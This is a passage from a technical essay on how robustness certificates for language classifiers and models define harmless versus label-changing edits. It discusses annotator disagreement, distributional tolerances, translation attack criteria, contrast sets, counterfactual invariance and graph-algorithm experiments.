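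Grice and Strawson acknowledge that people influenced by a mistaken theory might all sort examples in the same way and still be wrong about what they were sorting by. Their agreement would prove that there was some difference between the examples, though not necessarily the one they had in mind. That may be enough for a robustness guarantee. If annotators label new pairs of questions consistently, a certificate can hold their label fixed even if nobody can say exactly what it tracks. But their consistency wouldn't show that the label tracks meaning.

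Synonym lists cause a separate problem on these tasks, however well annotators agree. Suppose we pair the question "Is this film good?" with itself, which makes the two questions duplicates. If the list allows "fine" in place of "good", S(x) also contains the pair "Is this film good?" and "Is this film fine?", and a certificate requires the model to label that pair a duplicate too. We can do the same with any word on the list by putting it into a question, pairing the question with itself and making the substitution on one side. The list therefore determines the labels of all these pairs, and a model that labels them differently, even correctly, can't be certified on them.

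## What happens when annotators disagree or the system has no single task?

The same-label standard assumes that every text the oracle accepts has one correct label and that the system performs one stated task. But readers split almost evenly over how to label some texts, and translation systems and chatbots have no fixed list of labels.

### Disagreements that more annotators don't settle

Researchers usually collect a few labels for each text and keep the majority label, which makes sense if the minority labels are mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that assumption for entailment. They had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs, using a sliding scale for how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings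 each.

For 20% of the pairs, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a substantial second cluster of ratings. If each pair had one true answer and the rest were noise, its ratings should form a single cluster. The second clusters generally helped to predict ratings that the researchers had held back, so they weren't accidents of the sample. Annotators disagreed, for example, over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

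People disagreed more when they saw more context, even though context can supply what a lone sentence leaves out. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for pairs of single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when people also saw a paragraph. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could explain part of the increase.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 entailment pairs to build the ChaosNLI dataset. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For example, three of five annotators had said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of 100 later said this doesn't follow.

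Collecting more labels corrected that mistake, but people still disagreed about other pairs. Of 100 people told that a person was gliding with a huge parachute, 50 inferred that the person was falling to safety and 50 didn't. When Nie and colleagues gave a sample of the pairs to another 100 people, the majority chose the same label as the first group's majority on 94% of the sampled SNLI pairs and 86% of the sampled MNLI pairs.

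This affects certificates because certified accuracy treats the dataset's label as O(x). If that label is a minority view among annotators, a certificate proves that the model gives the minority's answer even to the unedited text. Examples whose majority label changed make up about 4% of SNLI's full development set and 5% of MNLI's.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all hold, whereas two readings of an ambiguous sentence can both be reasonable. Slips of attention still count as errors. ChaosNLI's annotators gave the expected label to about 92% of very easy pairs, so slips could explain the seven dissenters on the headphones pair but not an even split. Plank wants researchers to publish the individual labels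 and use the variation as information instead of removing it by a vote.

Recent work hasn't found an easy way to predict or remove this variation. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) found that features such as negation and quantifiers account for only a few percent of the differences in annotator disagreement across ChaosNLI. So someone building a perturbation set couldn't find the contested texts by searching for words such as "not" and "most".

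*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more evidence would reduce disagreement. For each of 225 statements, the same five people judged whether it followed from a photograph's caption, and later whether it followed from the photograph itself. Disagreement fell for 63 statements but rose for 85. People on both sides were also fairly confident, with average confidence at about 4.7 out of 6 even when they split three to two.

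### Comparing distributions of labels

We can keep this variation by replacing the label with the proportions in which people choose each label. Let q_x(y) be the share of readers who would give text x the label y. The total variation distance, which Riedler and colleagues use to compare judgements of captions and photographs, is half the sum of the differences between these shares:

D(x, x′) = ½ Σ |q_x(y) − q_x′(y)|, summed over all labels y.

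With two labels, D(x, x′) is the difference between the shares of readers who choose "positive" for x and for x′. We count x and x′ as equivalent if D(x, x′) is at most some tolerance d.

Suppose 80% of readers call review A positive, 70% call B positive and 60% call C positive, and let d be 10 points. A is equivalent to B, and B to C, but A is not equivalent to C because they are 20 points apart. The relation isn't transitive, so chains of permitted edits can drift, as they did with neighbouring word vectors. Five more 10-point steps would lead from C to a review that only 10% of readers call positive.

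Sorting reviews into fixed bands, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, would restore transitivity, but reviews at 69% and 71% would then count as different, while reviews at 61% and 69% would count as the same. Majority voting has the same problem because it uses two bands that meet at 50%.

Always measuring from the original review stops the drift. The distribution standard can still conflict with a classifier that has to give one answer, though. Reviews at 55% and 45% positive are equivalent when d is 10 points, but they have different majority labels. To rule this out, the original needs a margin. If x′ is within d of x, at least q_x(y) − d of readers give it the label y, so y keeps its majority throughout S(x) whenever

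q_x(y) > ½ + d.

Review A meets this condition, because at least 70% of readers would call every text in its set positive. A review at 55% doesn't.

A classifier could also output a distribution of its own. Suppose a certificate proves that this output stays within e of q_x for every text in S(x), and every text in S(x) is within d of x. The output is then within e + d of the readers' actual distribution for each edited text. If e is 5 points and d is 10, the classifier is off by at most 15 points.

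Overlapping sets also cause fewer conflicts. Review B belongs to the sets around both A and C. With e at 5 points, the certificates for A and C are incompatible, because one requires an output of at least 75% for B and the other requires at most 65%. With e at 10 points, an output of 70% satisfies both.

The main difficulty is measuring the distributions. If 70% of all readers would call a review positive, the share in a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.6 points. Two reviews with the same true share of 70% would therefore appear more than 10 points apart about one time in ten.

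The two groups of 100 people who labeled the same ChaosNLI pairs differed by an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shares of 80% and 70% are 0.08 to 0.10 apart on that scale, depending on the logarithm used, so a tolerance of 10 points is only slightly larger than the average difference between the two groups. An audit of 300 variants with 100 readers each would take 30,000 readings. A classifier's scores can't be assumed to replace the readers, since BERT's matched people's proportions poorly in both the 2019 and 2020 studies.

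Some systems also have to make a single decision, such as whether a spam filter delivers a message. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that human label variation is worth preserving for its own sake, but they accept that some settings need one outcome, such as courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority and record the dissent. A certificate could similarly hold the majority label fixed and give how small the majority might become within S(x), which is q_x(y) − d.

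### One guarantee for several tasks

Now suppose that readers agree, but one system performs a whole family F of tasks and a single guarantee has to be safe for all of them. Two texts are then equivalent only if

O_T(x) = O_T(x′) for every task T in F.

When a system has several tasks, the permitted edits are those permitted under every task. Adding a task can remove edits from this set but never add any. Of the five edits of the *Jaws* review, fewer remain permitted as tasks are added.

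| Labels that must stay the same | Edits still permitted |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | "movie" for "film", the formal version, *Alien*, the book |
| Sentiment and topic | "movie" for "film", the formal version, *Alien* |
| Sentiment, topic and formality | "movie" for "film", *Alien* |
| Sentiment, topic, formality and entailment | "movie" for "film" |

None of the four tasks rules out changing "last nite" to "last week", but adding a question about when the writer saw the film would. Adding a task whose answer depends only on sentiment, such as "Did the writer dislike the work?", would not rule out any more changes.

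A rich enough family of questions can capture sameness of meaning. Let F contain, for every sentence h, the question "Does h follow from the text?", and suppose x and x′ get the same answer to every question. Since x follows from itself, it must also follow from x′. By the same reasoning, x′ follows from x, so each text entails the other. Conversely, if each entails the other, whatever follows from one follows from the other, so their answers always match. This family is therefore equivalent to the two-way entailment test that Kuhn and colleagues use for sameness of meaning. Annotators can still disagree about entailment, and there are now infinitely many questions on which they might do so.

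When a task is about style, wording matters as well as meaning, as it did when the formality task was applied to the tidied-up review. In the extreme case mentioned earlier, one task is to decide whether a text is identical to x, so S(x) contains only x.

A general-purpose language model can receive any of these questions, as well as requests to count letters or correct spelling. A guarantee that held every possible answer fixed would permit no edits. But the prompt usually specifies the task, so we can let S(x) depend on the instruction. Fixing the spelling in a review is harmless if the instruction is "Is this review positive or negative?", but if it is "Correct the spelling in this review", the same edit removes the errors that the model should correct.

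This works for edits to the text when the instruction has a definite answer, but many instructions don't have one. Editing the instruction itself may also change the task.

### Translation

Translation is a single task, but a sentence can have many good translations. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed a label-free criterion for attacks on translation systems. An edit should preserve the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of the translation. Changing "he's very friendly" to "he's very adversarial" doesn't qualify because it changes the meaning of the source, so a good translator should change its output too.

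They score both halves from 0 to 1. Let s be the similarity between the original and edited source sentences. Let t be the similarity between the system's original output and a human reference translation, and t′ the similarity after the edit. The damage to the translation is

damage = (t − t′) / t,

or zero if the output has not moved further from the reference. An attack succeeds if s + damage > 1, which means that the translation has lost more than the source has. For example, if s is 0.85 and the edit cuts t from 0.60 to 0.45, the damage is 0.25 and the total is 1.10.

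Michel and colleagues treat human judgement as the best measure of similarity. Their raters used a scale from 0, for sentences with completely different meanings or no meaning, to 5, for well-formed sentences with essentially the same meaning. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when the two ratings differed.

Human ratings were too expensive for the larger experiments, so the researchers replaced them with chrF, an automatic measure that compares short runs of characters. On 900 pairs of French sentences, chrF had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, compared with 0.42 for BLEU, a common measure that requires exact word matches.

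They then compared three ways of editing three words in each sentence. The table shows the results for one French-to-English system.

| Edit | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Replace with one of the ten nearest words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Swap letters within the word | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Swapping letters was the only edit that on average met the criterion for every language and system tested. Replacing words with close neighbours, which are the usual source of synonym lists, didn't meet it here. These neighbours came from the translation system's own word vectors, which nobody had adjusted to separate words with opposite meanings.

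The automatic measure can be wrong about individual edits. In one example, swapping letters turned "C'était en Juillet 1969" into "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". A French reader would still understand it, but the source similarity was only 0.54. The system's output changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", which loses the month, but the recorded damage was zero, probably because the reference translation also began with "This is". The edit seems to satisfy the criterion, but its score of 0.54 is well short of success. The opposite mistake is also possible, since adding a short negation can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving most of its characters in place.

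The criterion also helped in training. Michel and colleagues trained systems only on edited sentences, each paired with the translation of the original. The quality score on ordinary French sentences fell from 55.7 to 53.4 when the edits were unrestricted replacements, but only to 55.6 when they were letter swaps. They attribute the larger drop to edited sentences for which the old translation was no longer acceptable, which is equivalent to training on a flipped label.

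For translation, preserving the meaning is close to preserving the correct answer. The two can still differ when style changes, because a tidied-up version of a casual message may need a more formal translation.

### Harmless changes to a prompt

In 2026, researchers who tested general-purpose language models usually said their edits preserved meaning or semantics, but they held different things fixed. Some did hold meaning fixed. For example, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) rewrites test questions with synonyms or different sentence structures, and requires each rewrite to keep the original's truth-conditional meaning (the conditions under which it would be true).

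Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, change a prompt's format or add typos and invisible characters, and describe the edited prompts as semantically equivalent to a human reader. They also derive certificates that bound, with a stated probability, how far random edits will move a model's scores. But their basic theorem treats an edit as random noise added to a row of numbers, so the proof doesn't use equivalence to a reader, just as the box around "great" didn't use sentiment.

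Other researchers use intent as the standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) rewords the instructions given to AI agents to test whether they understand the intent or have only memorised phrasings. A competent agent should identify the same task in every version.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reword factual questions in ways meant to preserve their "factual intent". A language model judges whether each rewording means the same as the original, and the researchers mark answers against the original question's correct answer. They trained a small model to write rewordings that pass this check but make another model answer incorrectly. On one dataset, GPT-5 got at least one of five rewordings wrong for 26% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Some of those answers may have been correct for the reworded question, because the training rewards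 any rewording that passes the judge and leads to an answer marked wrong, even if the question's meaning has changed.

*Brittlebench* calls an edit "semantics-preserving" if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. The paper describes this as defining preservation "behaviorally, on the basis of the task at hand", and contrasts it with an earlier definition based on intent. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) gives the characters in 341 mathematics problems new names and calls the changes "meaning-preserving" because the mathematical structure and the answer stay the same. A problem about Maria's apples doesn't mean the same as one about Tom's, so this is a same-label standard even though the paper describes it in terms of meaning.

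*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) combines the standards. It requires edited problems to keep the original numbers and correct answer, and it uses a language model to check the meaning. When text is added, however, the model only checks that the addition is irrelevant or non-essential. Even an irrelevant sentence adds information, so the problem's meaning has changed in the strict sense.

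The *perturber* catalogue uses different standards for different families of edits. Paraphrases are supposed to preserve the meaning, edits to a problem's reasoning preserve the answer, and edits to a schema, which describes a permitted data format, preserve the set of data it accepts. The service's judge checks only whether the meaning is preserved. It often counted a prompt with an added persona as changed, although a persona needn't alter the correct answer. It also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is surely a different question.

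For benchmark questions, keeping the correct answer the same is the most practical of these standards, because the benchmark already includes that answer and researchers use it to score the model. This standard is less useful for showing that a model is sensitive to wording. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" have the same answer, but a model that gets only one right may not know the fact needed for the other. To attribute the error to wording, researchers need questions that also have the same meaning.

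Intent is helpful for typos, since readers can usually tell what a writer was trying to type. But the same prompt can express different intents. Someone who writes "Tell me about Mercury" might mean the planet or the metal.

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. We can extend the label standard to them by letting A(x) be the set of acceptable responses to prompt x, and counting an edit from x to x′ as harmless if A(x′) = A(x). A classification question has one acceptable response, a sentence to translate has several, and a request for a poem has too many to list. People could still judge whether a poem written for one prompt would also be acceptable for the other.

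But those people will often disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each chatbot response, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the responses. Xu and colleagues cite a study of two datasets in which people compared chatbot responses. It found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to annotation error. Whether a response belongs to A(x) can therefore depend on whom we ask. A guarantee for a chatbot would have to compare the shares of people who accept a response to each prompt, which again means choosing a tolerance d.

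## Can a guarantee require a model to notice some edits as well as ignore others?

A classifier that labels every review positive gets a certificate for every positive review, whatever S(x) contains. A guarantee can rule out this classifier if it also lists edits that must change the label.

Such a specification has two parts. As before, S(x) contains the edited texts that should keep the label y. A separate set, C(x), contains edited texts whose correct label is different, each paired with its new label y′. The classifier has to satisfy

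f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x), and

f(x′) = y′ for every pair (x′, y′) in C(x).

The table applies this to the sentiment of "This is a good film". The scores come from the version of the earlier word-score model that gives "bad" −1.2, and the scores for the new words are invented.

| Edited review | Required answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| This is a good movie | positive | 1.5 |
| This is a great film | positive | 1.7 |
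| This is a good thriller | positive | 1.3 |
| This is a bad film | negative | −0.4 |
| This is a dull film | negative | −0.2 |
| This is not a good film | negative | −0.3 |

Every score in S(x) is above zero (the lowest is 1.3) and every score in C(x) is below zero (the highest is −0.2), so the model meets both requirements. Interval bound propagation could prove the same for a neural network, because it gives both a lower and an upper limit on each output.

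Writing down C(x) can also expose errors in a substitution list. If someone lists "bad" as a substitute for "good", "This is a bad film" belongs to both sets, and the model would have to give it two different answers. A program can find this contradiction by comparing the sets, but it will miss any bad substitution whose result isn't in C(x).

Label-flipping edits are harder to combine than label-preserving ones because two flips can cancel out. "This is not a bad film" contains two of the edits in the table and is mild praise. If we require a positive answer for it, no word-score model can meet the specification, because "not" would need a negative score to bring the total for "good" below zero and a positive score to bring the total for "bad" above zero.

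When a task has more than two labels, it matters that C(x) gives the new label. In their survey, Wang and colleagues write the requirement for label-flipping edits both as f(x′) = y′ and as f(x′) ≠ y. Suppose an edit turns a film review into a book review. A topic classifier that switches from "film" to "music" satisfies f(x′) ≠ y but is still wrong.

### Tests with edits that should change the answer

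Researchers were testing models on both kinds of edit before anyone tried to prove anything about them. CheckList, the testing tool that Ribeiro and colleagues built, pairs its invariance tests with directional expectation tests, which specify how an edit should move the output. In one of these, they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets addressed to airlines. If s(x) is the model's score for positive sentiment, the test requires

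s(x′) ≤ s(x) + 0.1.

Google's commercial system failed 34.6% of these tests in late 2019, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's and 5.0% for Amazon's. But a system that ignored the insult would pass because its score would stay the same, so these tests catch only scores that move in the wrong direction. CheckList's stricter directional tests specify the new label. For example, changing a name in one of two duplicate questions should change their label to non-duplicate. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies CheckList's kinds of test to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

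In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that change the correct label. The edited versions of one example form its contrast set. A model is consistent on the set if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly. The experts worked without consulting a model, which avoids the bias in studies of successful attacks.

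BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original IMDB test and 84.2% on edited versions of 488 reviews, where each edit flipped the correct label. It classified both reviews correctly in 77.8% of the pairs. People did about equally well on the original and edited reviews, at 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited ones weren't simply harder to read. BERT's error rates of 6.2% and 15.8% add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs in which it made a mistake. If the 93.8% applies to the same 488 reviews, this suggests that BERT was almost never wrong about both reviews in a pair. Because the two reviews have opposite labels, being wrong about exactly one means giving both the same answer, so nearly all the failures were cases where BERT's answer didn't change after the edit.

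Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals but 55.7% on revised ones. Training it on both kinds raised these scores to 81.7% and 92.0%, although this also gave it more data.

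The revisions show how hard it would be to list every text that belongs in C(x). One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put quotation marks around "realistic" to make it sarcastic. Others changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. A list of antonyms would include none of these changes. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average.

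Like attacks, these tests can reveal mistakes but can't rule them out. Gardner and colleagues therefore say contrast sets have only "negative predictive power".

### Ignoring one cause and nothing else

Another way to avoid excessive invariance is to specify more narrowly what a model should ignore. A guarantee against any two changed words makes the model ignore whatever those words express. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, instead name a single cause, Z, that should have no influence. Suppose Z is a film's genre, and let X(z) be the review as it would have read if the genre had been z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to genre if

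f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all genres z and z′.

For example, replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, shouldn't change the predicted star rating. Replacing "good" with "bad" doesn't change the genre, so the definition allows the predicted rating to change.

Counterfactual invariance doesn't require a classifier to respond to any edits. A classifier that always gives the same answer is counterfactually invariant to everything. When Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on entailment with a penalty for depending on negation words, too strong a penalty made it return the same label for every input.

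Which cause a model should ignore depends on the task. A website predicting how many readers will find a shoe review helpful may want predictions that don't depend on sentiment, so replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" shouldn't change the prediction. A sentiment classifier must change its answer for the same edit. Counterfactual invariance also differs from label preservation, because the cause a model is meant to ignore may affect the label. For example, enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. An invariant classifier would ignore this useful information.

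Nobody can check the definition directly, because we never see the review that the same person would have written about a film of another genre. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical patterns that an invariant classifier must show. The patterns depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A star rating expresses an opinion that also shapes the text, so among reviews with the same rating, predictions should have the same distribution for every genre. Readers cast helpfulness votes in response to the text. If sentiment and votes are associated only through a common cause, predictions should have the same distribution for favourable and unfavourable reviews overall.

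These patterns are necessary but not sufficient, because a change of genre could raise half of the individual predictions and lower the other half without altering their distribution. Still, training for the right pattern helped in an experiment by Veitch and colleagues. They attached a meaningless marker to "the" and "a", and made the marker correlate with the review's score. When they switched the marker, BERT models trained with the matching penalty changed their answers for 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best for those trained with the mismatched penalty.

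### Rules that may flip the label

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska include label-flipping edits in their definition of robustness. They start with a linguistic rule, which takes a text and a task and produces edited texts that their oracle accepts. Their rule for "shallow negation", which excludes nested negations, turns "the movie was good" into sentences such as "it is false that the movie is good". The correct label flips, and the model is supposed to change its prediction to match.

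Let p be the model's accuracy on ordinary texts and p′ its accuracy on texts that the rule produces. The model is semantically robust to the rule if

average p′ ≥ p − τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. With 90% ordinary accuracy and a tolerance of 5 points, the model has to get at least 85% of the edited texts right on average.

They tested small networks trained on the film-review sentences in SST-2. The test sentences came from templates, such as "This thriller movie is not very bad" (positive) and "It is false that this comedy movie is very good" (negative). The table gives percent accuracy before and after extra training on sentences containing negation.

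| Network | SST-2 | Negation, before | Negation, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| Convolutional | 90.8 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 91.0 | 47.7 | 63.9 |
| Self-attention | 89.6 | 47.9 | 59.5 |

None of these networks is semantically robust to negation at any reasonable tolerance, and before the extra training they all did worse than guessing. BERT did much better, scoring 79.3% on the templates and 85.5% on negated sentences that other researchers had collected.

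La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also trained networks with interval bound propagation and report that these did no better on linguistic rules than ordinary networks. Their results for negation are more mixed. At the two radii they tried, fully connected networks scored 38.5% and 42.5%, compared with 40.3% under ordinary training. Convolutional networks scored 49.5% and 47.2%, significantly better than the 37.5% under ordinary training. Robust training therefore didn't teach these networks to handle negation, but it doesn't seem to have caused their failure either. On sentences that mix praise and criticism, however, the fully connected networks fell from 47.1% to below 30%. The radii were tiny, at most 0.01 in a vector space about 3.17 wide, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger training.

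The templates fix the labels in advance, and some of them are debatable. A reader might well call "This thriller movie is not very bad" lukewarm rather than positive. A model whose prediction differed from the template's label would lose accuracy without clearly being wrong.

Semantic robustness also measures only average performance. A model with 85% accuracy on negated sentences could be wrong about every sentence that begins "It is false that", if these made up no more than 15% of the total. The condition is relative to the model's ordinary accuracy, so a poor model can pass too. A model that labels everything positive scores 50% on both a balanced test set and a balanced set of negated sentences, so it satisfies the condition even with zero tolerance.

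### Comparing how far edits move a text

A check by Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, a preprint from the company Ascendr, has to hold for every edit on a list, not just on average. It concerns encoders, which turn a whole text into a vector so that a search system can find documents with similar vectors. The standard here is meaning, so S(x) contains edits that preserve the meaning and C(x) contains edits that change it. If E(x) is the vector for x, the check computes

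R_keep = the largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² for x′ in S(x),

R_change = the smallest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² for x′ in C(x),

and passes if R_change − R_keep > 0. Every meaning-changing edit on the list then moves the vector further than any meaning-preserving one. An encoder that gives all texts the same vector fails, since both quantities are zero. Koomullil calls the property selective sensitivity.

To see how often it holds, Koomullil had GPT-5 write 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits for each of 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Three other language models checked the edits. A second experiment used 64 long passages from the same dataset. The table gives the share of texts that passed.

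| Encoder | Short questions | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 30% | 100% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 20% | 98% |

Koomullil attributes the result for short questions to encoders responding strongly to wording, since a paraphrase may replace most of the words while a negation adds only one or two. The pass rate also depended heavily on the type of edit. With the stronger encoder, 97% of questions passed when the harmless edits changed only details such as spacing and capital letters and the meaning-changing edits swapped one named entity for another. Only 45% passed when the harmless edits were heavy paraphrases and the meaning-changing edits altered a single attribute, such as a date.

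The result for long passages is surprising, because changing one detail in a long text should move its vector less. With the stronger encoder, the median difference between R_change and R_keep was 0.39, so for half the passages, even the meaning-changing edit nearest to the original had a cosine similarity to it of at most about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). That is a large shift for one detail in about 110 tokens. GPT-5 may have rewritten much more of the passages when it changed their meaning, in which case the two experiments differ in more than length.

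Koomullil's machine-checked theorem covers only the meaning-preserving edits. It proves that if a document's vector has length 1, replacing x with any text in S(x) changes the similarity to that document by at most the square root of R_keep. Selective sensitivity is calculated separately, on at most 40 listed edits per question, and doesn't prove that a search system will react correctly. With the stronger encoder, every long passage passed, but paraphrasing still changed the top ten search results 63% of the time.

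The check also depends on someone having sorted the edits correctly. Suppose two paraphrases move a text's vector by squared distances of 0.10 and 0.25, and two meaning-changing edits move it by 0.20 and 0.60. The check fails because R_change − R_keep is 0.20 − 0.25, which is negative. If a judge mistakes the edit at 0.20 for a paraphrase, R_keep is still 0.25 but R_change rises to 0.60, and the check passes without any error in the arithmetic.

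Koomullil's formal proof lists a "ParaphraseOracle" among its assumptions, and the paper classes it with those that mathematics can never remove. The three judges agreed well, with a kappa of at least 0.887 for each pair, but language models can make the same mistake. Agreement was much lower in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), where two language models decided which edits were acceptable and their kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 depending on the kind of edit. One model accepted 88–97% of the edits meant as harmless controls, while the other accepted 44–72%.

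### Proving that a model responds

Some proofs do restrict how a model responds to edits. *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* uses interval bound propagation on entailment models to verify that deleting words never makes a model more confident in its prediction. The aim is to catch models that ignore large parts of a text. This rule doesn't suit every task, because deleting "but the sound was terrible" from a favourable review should make a sentiment classifier more confident that the review is positive.

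*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proves a related property, monotonicity, for all possible inputs, not just those near a test example. If two inputs differ only in feature j, and g is the classifier's score for malicious content, then

x_j ≤ x′_j implies g(x) ≤ g(x′).

An attacker who can only add to that feature can't make a malicious item look more innocent. A model usually needs a special design to guarantee this. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) gives an example with quantity words. An ordinary linear classifier on top of a language model could label a proportion of 30% as "most" and put 70% in a lower category, because other parts of the internal representation outweigh the proportion.

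A model that gives every input the same score satisfies the deletion rule, monotonicity, and CheckList's test with added insults. To force a model to respond to an edit, a specification must require either a minimum change in score, such as s(x′) ≤ s(x) − 0.3, or a specific new label.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves two requirements at once, but for changes to a model rather than to a text. It proves that a change removed one skill and preserved others, for every sequence of tokens and for small shifts in the tokens' vectors. These proofs cover small networks, including a simple transformer, and a looser method extends them to a standard transformer design. The paper also proves that no finite set of deterministic tests on a model's outputs can certify that a skill is gone.

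For edits to the input, the clearest work on both requirements comes from graph algorithms, where a computer can work out every correct label. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained networks to find minimum spanning trees. Given a set of points and possible links with costs, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects all the points. The network labels each link as in or out of the tree. A link is out exactly when it is the most expensive one on some loop, which allowed Dong and Qin to prove what three edits do to the correct labels:

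- Attaching a new graph by one link creates no loop through the old links, so all their labels stay the same.
- Attaching a new graph by two links creates a loop through both graphs. Dong and Qin kept the cases in which an old link's label changed, and proved that exactly one such link drops out of the tree.
- Lowering the cost of an unused link far enough brings it into the tree and pushes another link out.

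They then trained a graph transformer to ignore graphs attached by one link. With graphs of 16 points, it wrongly changed an old label in 0.52% to 2.02% of cases, depending on the training method, down from 2.91%. But it also responded less often to graphs attached by two links, in 66.0–79.0% of cases, down from 97.6%. It still responded to changed costs in about 99.5% of cases, and its ordinary accuracy barely changed. Testing only with changed costs would therefore not have revealed the harm from training.

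A test for excessive invariance should therefore use label-flipping edits of the same form as the edits the model learned to ignore. This similarity in form may help explain why the models that Chen and colleagues hardened against synonym swaps failed more often on MNLI's antonym swaps, which also replace words, but not significantly more often on negations. Their balanced training uses label-flipping edits of the same form as the label-preserving ones.

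Dong and Qin avoided the loss of sensitivity when they ran the ordinary network separately on each block, a part of the graph that stays connected when any one point is removed. Attaching a graph by one link doesn't alter the existing blocks, so the network's answers for them can't change. This method removed all the wrong changes and kept the response to both kinds of label-changing edit. Only the invariance is guaranteed, though. For the other edits, Dong and Qin proved what the correct labels were but measured the network's responses on samples.

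No published certificate for a text classifier seems to prove both requirements. The recent ones by Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues guarantee only that the answer stays the same. To prove both, someone has to supply C(x) with correct labels, and no algorithm computes those labels for text. This is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic, at least for small networks.
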